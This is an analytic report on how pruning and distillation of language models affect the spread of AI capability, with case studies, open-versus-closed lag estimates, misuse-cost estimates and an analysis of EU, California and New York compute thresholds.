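Smaller developers are more relevant to the spread of AI. The Bielik project brings together engineers from several Polish companies, a university and the public computing centre Cyfronet. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the team pruned the project's main model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion parameters. They removed ten of its 50 layers and about a fifth of its feed-forward channels, then distilled it with NVIDIA's Minitron recipe.

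Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026, *Bielik 11B v3*) had built the parent model from Mistral 7B. They duplicated its 32 layers, removed some where the two copies met, and trained the resulting 50-layer model on another 1.1 trillion tokens. More than half of the documents in their collection were Polish. The training took about 7 × 10²² FLOP, so the project could already handle a much larger run than pruning required.

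Kinas and colleagues used 16 NVIDIA H200 chips for the pruning. Distilling each candidate took two to three days, and the whole search took about three weeks. Even if the chips ran nonstop, the search would have used about 8,100 GPU-hours, or $22,000 at the H100 price used earlier (an H200 usually costs more). They don't report the total number of training tokens, but at 25 to 50 per cent utilisation, each candidate would have trained on roughly 10 to 31 billion.

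NVIDIA gave the project free use of its chips through its cloud service. Its engineers also provided technical support, and one of them is a co-author. The project did the later instruction training on Cyfronet's machines under a public computing grant. The result shows that a small national project can prune a model with help from a chip company and a public computing centre. It's weaker evidence about what such a project could do alone, although the software is open and the sums are modest.

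The finished model kept 90.1 per cent of its parent's performance, averaged over many tests, and produced text about 50 per cent faster. On the main Polish leaderboard it scored 62.5, against 65.9 for the parent. On one set of knowledge questions it kept 86 per cent of the parent's accuracy, but only 77 per cent of the parent's score on a measure that gives zero for guessing.

Much of the model's final score also came after distillation. It scored 50.7 on the Polish benchmarks before instruction training and 62.3 after three passes through about 20 million instructions and dialogues. Part of that rise is because base models are bad at following a test's format, but most newcomers would not have those 20 million examples.

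Kinas and colleagues argue that distilling a larger model works much better than ordinary training at this size, because their pruned model far outscored the first 7B Bielik. The first Bielik came from an earlier generation and was trained differently, so the comparison shows little about pruning. A better comparison is with the project's Bielik-4.5B, which is from the same generation and has 4.8 billion parameters despite its name. The pruned model beat it by 6.3 points on the main leaderboard. But even though the pruned model has about 53 per cent more parameters, it led by less than a point on medical exam questions and tied on a test of difficult Polish texts.

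Pruning also did not open the model to a wholly new group of users, because Ociepa and colleagues had already chosen the parent's size so that it would run on consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory. The pruned version needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which suits many gaming cards.

### A Korean telephone company

*Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two models that KT, formerly Korea Telecom, built for Korean and English. KT trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, repeated some of its layers to reach 11.5 billion parameters, and trained it further. It then pruned this model to about 5 billion parameters, distilled it, and pruned and distilled it again to get Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, which has 2.3 billion parameters.

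KT kept all 48 layers and narrowed them, reducing the hidden size from 4,096 to 1,792. In the second round, it used both the 5B and the 11.5B model as teachers, one after the other. The 5B model was closer to the student in size and took less compute to run than the 11.5B model.

KT is one of the few developers to publish its training compute. Mini took 4.57 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2.6 per cent of the 1.74 × 10²³ used for the larger model. Mini's figure covers only the student, and including the teachers' compute would roughly double it. If the figure covers both rounds of distillation, it corresponds to roughly 150 to 330 billion tokens.

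Before committing to this approach, KT tested it on a model with 1.8 billion parameters, comparing a pruned and distilled version with one trained from scratch. The distilled version took about 4.5 times less compute, though the real reduction was smaller if KT left out the teacher's compute here too. It did better on most of eight benchmarks. It scored 42.5 on MMLU, against 26.9 for the scratch version, which was barely above guessing. On three other benchmarks the two were within about a point of each other, and the scratch version was slightly ahead on one of them, a set of factual questions.

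This is evidence that pruning can help a company outside the leading AI laboratories produce a second, smaller model. It doesn't show that pruning enabled KT to start developing models, because KT had already used almost 40 times as much compute on the parent model as on the smaller one.

### Starting from OpenAI's weights

Far fewer reports describe pruning another developer's model. In the recent ones, the model pruned most often is gpt-oss-120B, an MoE model whose weights OpenAI published in 2025.

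NVIDIA has also pruned OpenAI's GPT-OSS. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 88 billion parameters, mainly by removing a quarter of its experts. They also limited how much earlier text some of its attention layers can use, which saves memory on long texts. OpenAI's training data is private, so they took prompts from a public NVIDIA dataset, generated answers with the parent model, and distilled the pruned model on 84 billion tokens of the resulting text. This avoids the problem that Sreenivas and colleagues had with Llama and Mistral NeMo, because the parent's predictions fit text that it generated itself.

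After some reinforcement learning, the 88B model scored an average of 0.8 per cent higher than its parent when both reasoned at length, and 8.2 per cent higher when both reasoned briefly. As with Ministral 3, the extra training is a likelier explanation for these gains than the pruning. The model also processed long texts 1.6 times as fast as its parent on eight H100s.

Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that specialises in compressing models, is a better example of a new actor. In February 2026 it released an improved version of HyperNova 60B, which it describes as gpt-oss-120B compressed by half (Multiverse Computing, 2026). The *HyperNova 60B 2602* model card attributes the compression to the company's proprietary CompactifAI technology, so the method may not be pruning in the ordinary sense.

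In September the company followed this with a far larger model. Multiverse Computing's *Introducing Quasar 438B* reports a score of 43 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The company says this is the highest score of any European model. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 30, and the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Two weeks later, Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data* described an update that removed the political refusals Quasar had "inherited from its base model". That base model almost certainly came from another developer, because Multiverse had released no large model before Quasar.

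If so, a company that had never trained a large model overtook Mistral on this index by reworking another developer's model. That is close to what the argument about proliferation predicts. However, most of Quasar's ability presumably came from its parent model, which was available to anyone with enough hardware before Multiverse modified it. Multiverse is also well funded. It raised $570 million in July, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *AI model compression startup Multiverse raises $570M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

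At the other extreme, one user pruned gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger open models, at home with a single gaming graphics card. The user's model page, *gpt oss 120b reap 48*, describes ranking the experts with REAP one layer at a time, because the card's 16 gigabytes of memory were far too little to hold the whole model. For calibration, the user took 60 prompts from a system that scores job applications and added the full model's answers to them. With the prompts alone, the pruned model stopped producing answers in the right format. The user did no retraining, and the resulting model is a tool for one narrow job.

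### Who owned the parent

The table brings these projects together.

| Developer | Derived model | Parent | Whose parent | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Its own | Up to 9 trillion tokens |
| Mistral | Ministral 3, 14B, 8B and 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | Its own | 1 to 3 trillion tokens |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Its own | 213 billion tokens |
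| NVIDIA | Star Elastic, 23B and 12B | Nemotron 30B | Its own | 160 billion tokens |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Puzzle 75B | Nemotron 3 Super 120.7B | Its own | 120 billion tokens, then up to 100 billion at each longer length |
| Alibaba | SlimQwen 23B | Qwen3-Next 80B | Its own | 400 billion tokens |
| KT | Mi:dm 2.0 Mini 2.3B | Mi:dm 2.0 Base 11.5B | Its own | 4.57 × 10²¹ FLOP, without teachers |
| Bielik project | Bielik-Minitron 7.35B | Bielik 11B v3 | Its own, built on Mistral 7B | 16 H200s for 2 to 3 days per candidate |
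| NVIDIA | gpt-oss-puzzle 88B | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's | 84 billion tokens |
| Multiverse | HyperNova 60B | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's | Proprietary method |
| Multiverse | Quasar 438B | Unnamed base model | Almost certainly another developer's | Proprietary method |
| One user | gpt-oss-120b with fewer experts | gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI's | None; one 16 GB graphics card |

Eight of the 12 projects pruned the developer's own model, and four pruned someone else's. Only those four could be evidence of a new actor gaining an ability, because a company that prunes its own model has already trained a larger one. Of the developers behind those four, NVIDIA is not really a new actor, which leaves Multiverse and the lone user. The Bielik project is a partial case. It could not have built the larger model it pruned so cheaply without Mistral's weights, but it gained that ability by extending and retraining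 Mistral's model before it pruned anything.

A few outsiders also pruned models in the earlier experiments, including Xia and colleagues at two universities, Lasby and colleagues at Cerebras, and Jha working alone. Most of them were researchers testing a method rather than organisations that needed a model and had no other way to get one.

Published reports are also a skewed sample. Large companies write them partly to advertise their models, while a small firm that prunes a model for its own use has little reason to tell anyone. Outsiders know of Hostinger's experiments only because Rasymas and Kvedaras wrote them up. Failures are even harder to find. Kinas and colleagues mention that one of their candidate shapes trained unstably, but they had others to use instead. A team whose only attempt failed would probably publish nothing, so we can't use these reports to estimate how many people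 have tried pruning or how often it worked for them.

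## Observations of the market: do pruned models drive the spread?

Developers' reports can't show how many people prune models, but public information about which models are free to download, how they score and what hardware they need provides some indirect evidence. Strong models reach ordinary hardware quickly, often within a year, but there is much less evidence that pruning is the reason.

### Last year's frontier on a gaming card

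In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI estimated that it takes 6 to 12 months after the world's best model is released before somebody with a good gaming computer can run one as capable. They assumed a computer with one NVIDIA RTX 5090, the top gaming graphics card at the time, which cost less than $2,500.

They began by working out the largest model that such a card can hold:

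memory needed = weights + stored attention data + about 2 gigabytes of overhead

With 4-bit quantization, each parameter takes about 0.54 bytes. The attention data that a model stores while processing text takes another 6.6 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens. On these assumptions, an RTX 5090 can run a model of about 40 billion parameters, and the older RTX 4090 can run one of about 27 billion. Somala and Emberson fitted a straight line to the scores over time of the best open models within these limits. They fitted another to the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the gap between the lines in months.

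The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond (science questions), 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. These three results overlap, because the index includes the other two tests. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the lag was 12.4 months. On GPQA Diamond, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75.

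Somala and Emberson warn that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. For example, in their data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61.1 on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 51.9 to Claude's 77, a difference that anyone who used both models would probably have noticed.

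The assumption about text length also overstates what small machines can run. Models that reason at length often write 20,000 tokens, which raises the attention data to about 15 gigabytes. By the same calculation, an RTX 5090 could hold a model of only about 25 billion parameters. Users can run larger models with harsher quantization or by keeping part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory, but they lose quality or speed.

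### Behind by three months, or by seven

Without a size limit, open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, also at Epoch AI, put their average lag since January at four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which it would still have matched the best closed model.

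Their definition of "level" is generous. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would have raised the lag to six months.

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The plausible ranges were about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini. Kimi was therefore behind under the strict rule, but could easily count as level with Gemini under the generous one.

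The May estimate was slightly higher than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. It's hard to say whether the gap grew, because the index's scale has apparently changed. Epoch had described the earlier gap as about seven points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than three points apart on the May 2026 version of the index.

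Several newer estimates use other tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the institute's tests of models on hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes Epoch's own index of hacking ability. The newest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

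| Estimate, 2026 | Test | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the strict rule |
| AISI, July | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |

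Part of the spread comes from timing. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though only the date had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, which is why Epoch averages over a whole period.

The choice of test matters at least as much. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the Chinese company Z.ai said its GLM-5.3 had beaten the leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. Epoch's broader index put the same model six to seven months behind. An extrapolation can go wrong for the same reason. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in the shrinking gap on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would reach zero around 3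 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a three-month gap on another Artificial Analysis index.

A short lag on benchmarks also does not guarantee a useful model. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was only 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay for.

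The best open models are also far too big for a gaming card. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would take roughly 600 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten index points below the overall leader, and the best for a single GPU scored 23 points below the leader.

### What else could explain the catching up

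Pruning can hardly affect the lag between the best open and closed models, because somebody has to release a strong open model before anyone can prune it. An exception would be a derived model that improves on its parent through further training, as Multiverse's Quasar may have done. Pruning could shorten the further delay before a model of similar ability fits on a smaller machine, but several other causes also affect that delay.

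Epoch's explanation for the gaming-card result includes the growth of open models, distillation and better graphics chips. Developers have also made small models better simply by training them for longer, on much more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, reports that the amount of training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

Quantization has played a large part in improving the models that run on laptops. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, the maximum available throughout the period. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits in that memory only when many of its weights are stored in about two bits each. The rest of the improvement presumably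 came from DeepSeek training a much better model than any available two years earlier.

Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems, can also make a model more capable without changing its size. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". All of that progress would count towards a shorter lag.

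If pruning were a major cause of the spread, pruned models should be common among the best small ones. Epoch's data for the gaming-card study list more than 40 entries, and none has a name or note that identifies it as pruned. Several were instead trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This is only a rough check, because the list leaves out models without suitable scores, developers don't always mention pruning, and the study came out four months before Mistral released Ministral 3. A list made today would probably include a few pruned models.

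Counting the derived models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, would be more direct, but the site has no standard label for pruned models. Its labels are fine-tune, adapter (a small set of added weights), merge and quantized version, so a pruned model may appear as a fine-tune or without any listed parent. Raw counts would also be misleading, because one person can upload ten quantized versions of a model in an afternoon, and each would count as much as a pruned model that took a team weeks to make and that thousands of people use.

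Researchers could in principle trace a model's ancestry from its weights. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) lists this among methods for monitoring open models. AISI adds that people can evade such methods with some effort, and that the main obstacle is probably getting the sites that distribute models to build them in. Until that happens, any estimate of the share of open models made by pruning would depend heavily on what uploaders disclose.

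### Why not download a small model?

Even with a reliable count of pruned models, we couldn't tell how much pruning had contributed to the spread of AI, because most people who use them could have used another small model. Alibaba, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all offer free models that fit on a gaming graphics card, usually with instruction training already done. Reproducing the 4.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B would cost an outsider about $27,000 in computing, before any instruction training.

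The relevant comparison is therefore between a pruned model and the best free model that runs on the same machine. On the evidence so far, the difference is often small. NVIDIA's 6-billion-parameter model, pruned from Qwen3-8B, scored 2.5 points higher on MMLU than Alibaba's free 4-billion-parameter model, but Minitron 4B was far worse at school mathematics than a much smaller Qwen model. A user who wants to keep the large model's abilities can often quantize it instead of pruning it.

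People without a suitable machine can also pay to run a large open model on someone else's, so for most legitimate users the model's size matters only through the price. AISI estimated that processing 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, had open weights.

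Mozilla also asked 1,411 developers what made open models hard to use. The most common answer, from 27 per cent, was the cost of infrastructure or computing, which pruning can reduce. But about as many named security and compliance, maintenance, or the difficulty of deployment, and a pruned model would have the same problems. Only 17 per cent said the models weren't good enough.

### Where pruning still adds something

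The objection is weaker when nobody offers a model of the right size. OpenAI released gpt-oss in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and nothing in between. NVIDIA's 88-billion-parameter version and Multiverse's 60-billion-parameter version fill part of that gap, and either might suit a company whose server runs the larger original slightly too slowly. Quantization also offers intermediate file sizes, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations per token.

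A developer might also publish a very large model with no small version. If the model were unusually good at, say, a language that other developers neglect, pruning could bring that ability to smaller machines. But it would be hard to prune such a model far enough. Cutting Ergo from 1.1 trillion parameters to the 40 billion that fit on an RTX 5090 would mean removing more than 96 per cent of them. When Krishnakumar and colleagues removed 94 per cent of a model, the inherited weights added only 1.6 points after a short training run. Mistral pruned a model from 24 billion parameters to 3 billion in stages, but needed to train on a trillion tokens or more.

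The case for pruning is stronger for specialist models. Jha's coding model and the home user's tool for scoring job applications took very little compute, because deleting experts from an MoE model needs no retraining. For such work, a user might well get more from a strong model pruned to half its size than from a small general one. Deleting experts also gives a newcomer a useful derived model for the least compute, although the newcomer still has to compare it with a quantized version of the full parent.

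Pruning can also give a head start to someone who plans to train a small model further, as Xia and colleagues found when their pruned model overtook an existing small one. The pruned model starts with weights from a much larger training run. Meta used 184,320 chip-hours to train LLaMA2-7B, more than 60 times what Xia and colleagues needed to prune it to 2.7 billion parameters and retrain it.

The advantage of pruning depends on the parent model being much better than the available small models, which is less likely now that companies train small models on tens of trillions of tokens. The parent may still be much better in a neglected language or a narrow subject, where the free small models were trained on little relevant text.

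I think the strongest reply is that some of the free small models exist because of pruning. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make two of the Llama 3.2 models, and Mistral made all of Ministral 3 this way. Someone who downloads Ministral 3 instead of pruning a model still benefits from pruning. The method can therefore spread AI through a few large companies that prune models and release them for millions of people to download. But pruning isn't essential to the supply of good small models, since Alibaba got similar scores by training its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Without pruning, there would probably be fewer good small models, or they would come out later.

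### Four simulated campaigns

Small models can cause harm whether or not they were pruned. Puri (2026) argues in *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, that rules aimed at large amounts of compute leave the risks from models with fewer than 30 billion parameters largely uncovered.

The paper begins with scores for more than 5,000 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri took the models that had reached a given average score on six benchmarks and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. Hugging Face stopped running the leaderboard in February 2025, according to Epoch, so that year probably ended well before the paper came out. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of the models to the benchmarks. The data don't separate pruned models from small models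 trained from scratch.

Puri then estimated the computing needed for four harmful campaigns, each based on a real case:

| Campaign | Scale in the original case or simulation |
|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails to a company's staff | About 1,000 employees, ten emails each, over two weeks |
| Political posts from automated accounts | About 65,000 posts from 13,000 accounts |
| Fake nude images | About 100,000 images in a month |
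| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Spoken replies within seconds |

To get the estimates, Puri measured how much computation an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre chip, did to produce text, images and speech in simulations that varied the number and length of the messages, the size of the model and other settings. Puri then raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for steps the simulations had missed, and cut the lower ones tenfold to allow for more efficient ways of running the models. Ten V100s, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any campaign.

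The political campaign shows why pruning hardly matters for this kind of harm. Puri's largest version has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, written by a 30-billion-parameter model. The rule for a forward pass gives:

2 × 30 billion × 100,000 × 100 = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

At the H100 price and utilisation used earlier, that costs about $2. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, so the real figure might be $20. Halving the model's size would save half of that. It would also matter little for memory, since a 30-billion-parameter model already fits on a gaming card at four bits. The image campaign doesn't use a language model.

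Puri appears to be wrong that each of five ordinary uses of AI takes more computing than any of the campaigns. The paper's estimate for a day of transcribing calls in a call centre is 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP. By the usual rule for estimating computing, even the smallest version of the political campaign takes about 10¹⁶ FLOP, at least a hundred times as much. More importantly, the harmful campaigns are still small enough to go unnoticed among ordinary workloads.

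It is less certain that the small models could do the job well. Puri cites a study in which open models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. For fraudulent emails, the evidence comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that some open models of up to about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it on Chatbot Arena (now LM Arena), where ordinary users vote on models' answers. Those votes don't measure how well a model can deceive employees, though it would be surprising if none of the newer models could write a convincing email. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size could run the campaigns.

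### Attacks that need a stronger model

Fraud and propaganda mostly need large amounts of fluent text, but attacking a computer network requires finding weaknesses and completing many steps in the right order. AISI tested models on a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a well-protected real network.

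CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was stronger. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to it, according to Axios, but by October Epoch was counting it as an open-weight model. Epoch's researchers then showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

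An attacker who wants this level of ability has good reason to use the full model. When Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, the model lost more than half of its score on multi-turn tool use, a skill that long attacks depend on. Its ability to fix software bugs stayed intact, so a pruned model might still be good at finding flaws. The pruning experiments described earlier didn't test hacking directly. Somebody who can spend $1,000 on an attack can probably rent a machine that holds the full model.

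The effect of pruning on the danger from biological weapons is harder to judge. Puri points out that designing a dangerous pathogen might take little compute, although making it would still require a laboratory. A small model may not know enough to help. Pruned models tend to lose facts as they shrink, so pruning seems more likely to reduce this danger than to add to it, unless the retraining text restores the knowledge.

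AISI's main concern is open weights in general, which can let harmful abilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly". It treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as time for defenders to prepare. Pruning doesn't shorten that time, since the parent model has to be released first. But it might let more people run a dangerous model privately afterwards, including people who would avoid a hosting company for fear of being noticed. OpenAI has closed the accounts of people who were using its models for cyberattacks, and Puri expects such measures to make offline models more attractive.

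The known cases of misuse provide little evidence about pruning. People downloaded DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude images, more than 95,000 times in its first week. Its image model was small, but its developers had adapted it from pix2pix, a design that was small to begin with. In August 2026 Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Agents" may mean software that directs a model, so the description alone isn't enough to determine how large the model was or how it was made.

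Broader crime figures are even less informative. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023, but that total includes fraud committed without AI. Reports of attacks rarely name the model, as Puri notes, so investigators could have found a pruned model without the public hearing about it.

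## Legal and policy analysis: what rules based on compute catch

Lawmakers in several jurisdictions use training compute to identify the most powerful AI models early, because developers can estimate it before training starts. Pruning makes this harder, because a pruned model may take a few thousand dollars of computing to make while its weights carry over the results of a training run that cost millions. The EU counts the compute used to train the original model but usually places no duties on the person who pruned it. California and New York set their thresholds so high, and define developers so narrowly, that almost nobody who prunes somebody else's model will have duties under their laws.

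### Two thresholds in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models these duties cover. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is only a guide, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and an exceptionally versatile model below it still is.

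Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The documentation duty does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and guard against theft, whether or not the model is open. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it is equally capable.

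These rules seem unchanged since the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's account of the amendments that took effect in July 2026, still gives 10²³ as the threshold and mentions no new test for modified models. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, apparently by mistake.) But the Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

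### Whether inherited compute counts

A developer who builds on existing weights must add the compute that trained them to the new model's cumulative total. The guidelines give weight initialisation as an example, which covers pruning because retraining starts from the parent's remaining weights. A model pruned from a parent trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP therefore also has a total above 10²⁵ FLOP, however little retraining it receives.

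In distillation, by contrast, the compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total. In NVIDIA's Minitron method, the same parent model supplies the weights and acts as the teacher, so a company could try to exclude that model's training compute. The better reading is that this compute still counts, because the derived model contains the parent's weights.

The guidelines are less clear about the 10²³ threshold. For models without systemic risk, they define training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and the passage on inherited weights mentions only the cumulative total. A reader could reasonably conclude that the parent model's training doesn't count toward this lower threshold.

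Companies that prune their own models face a simpler rule. Under the guidelines, anything a provider does to its model after the large pre-training run, such as distillation, quantization or merging, is part of the same model's lifecycle. On this view, Mistral could treat the Ministral 3 models as later versions of Mistral Small 3.1 and update its existing documentation, although a regulator might see a trillion tokens of retraining as a new pre-training run.

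### One third of the parent's compute

The Commission treats an outsider who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission checks whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose a European developer repeats what Sreenivas and colleagues did and makes a 4.5-billion-parameter model from Llama 3.1 8B:

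1. Meta trained the parent on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The parent is a general-purpose model, well below the threshold for systemic risk.
2. The derivation takes 8.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, including teacher correction and the teacher's forward passes. That is 1.2 per cent of the parent's compute.
3. A third of the parent's compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 27 times what the developer used.
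4. The developer is therefore not a provider and has none of the duties above. Meta is still the provider of the parent, and because it released that model before August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

If the developer couldn't find out or estimate the parent model's compute, the guidelines would use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, and the derivation takes about a quarter of that amount.

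To reach a third of Llama's compute by ordinary training, the developer would have to retrain the small model on about nine trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $740,000 at the rental price used earlier. Meta used up to nine trillion tokens for its pruned Llama 3.2 models. If an outsider had done this with the three-billion-parameter version, training the student would have taken 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, still under the limit. But Meta also used two teachers, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. If both processed all the text and their forward passes count, the total rises to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far over the limit. The guidelines are unclear on whether teachers' forward passes count.

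The Commission says it made the test relative because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would be harsher on people who modify large models. That makes sense for fine-tuning, where the model stays the same size. With pruning, the retrained model is smaller than its parent, so the limit allows much more text. The developer in the example could retrain on 60 per cent as many tokens as Meta used for the parent before becoming a provider.

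The relative test also treats similar efforts differently. Someone who trains a three-billion-parameter model from scratch on six trillion tokens uses 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP and becomes a provider. If they instead used that compute to prune and retrain a parent model that took 10²⁵ FLOP, they would not become a provider, even though the pruned model may well be more capable, because they would have used only about 1 per cent of the parent's compute.

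Deleting experts from an MoE model involves no training, so it counts as zero under the compute criterion however much the model changes. The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and calls it mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Modifiers who do become providers normally have to document only their own changes and new training data, but those who modify a systemic-risk model also take on the duties for systemic risk.

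Regulators could instead measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes a way to compare a model's abilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after modification, with proxies such as compute and data as a fallback. A direct comparison would detect that someone had deleted half the experts, but it would also flag many harmless models, since even mild compression changes many of a model's answers. To be useful, it would have to distinguish gains in dangerous abilities from ordinary damage.

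### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original run, later fine-tuning and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum interprets this as a cumulative count in *California's SB 53*, so a model pruned from a frontier model would also count as one.

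But the duties fall on developers, and the law defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train the model. Somebody who prunes a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, using 1 per cent of that compute, has used 10²⁴ operations, which cost about $3 million instead of $300 million. On the natural reading, this person has no duties, though no court seems to have tested that reading. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's analysis, advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the New York law, which uses the same definition, covers them.

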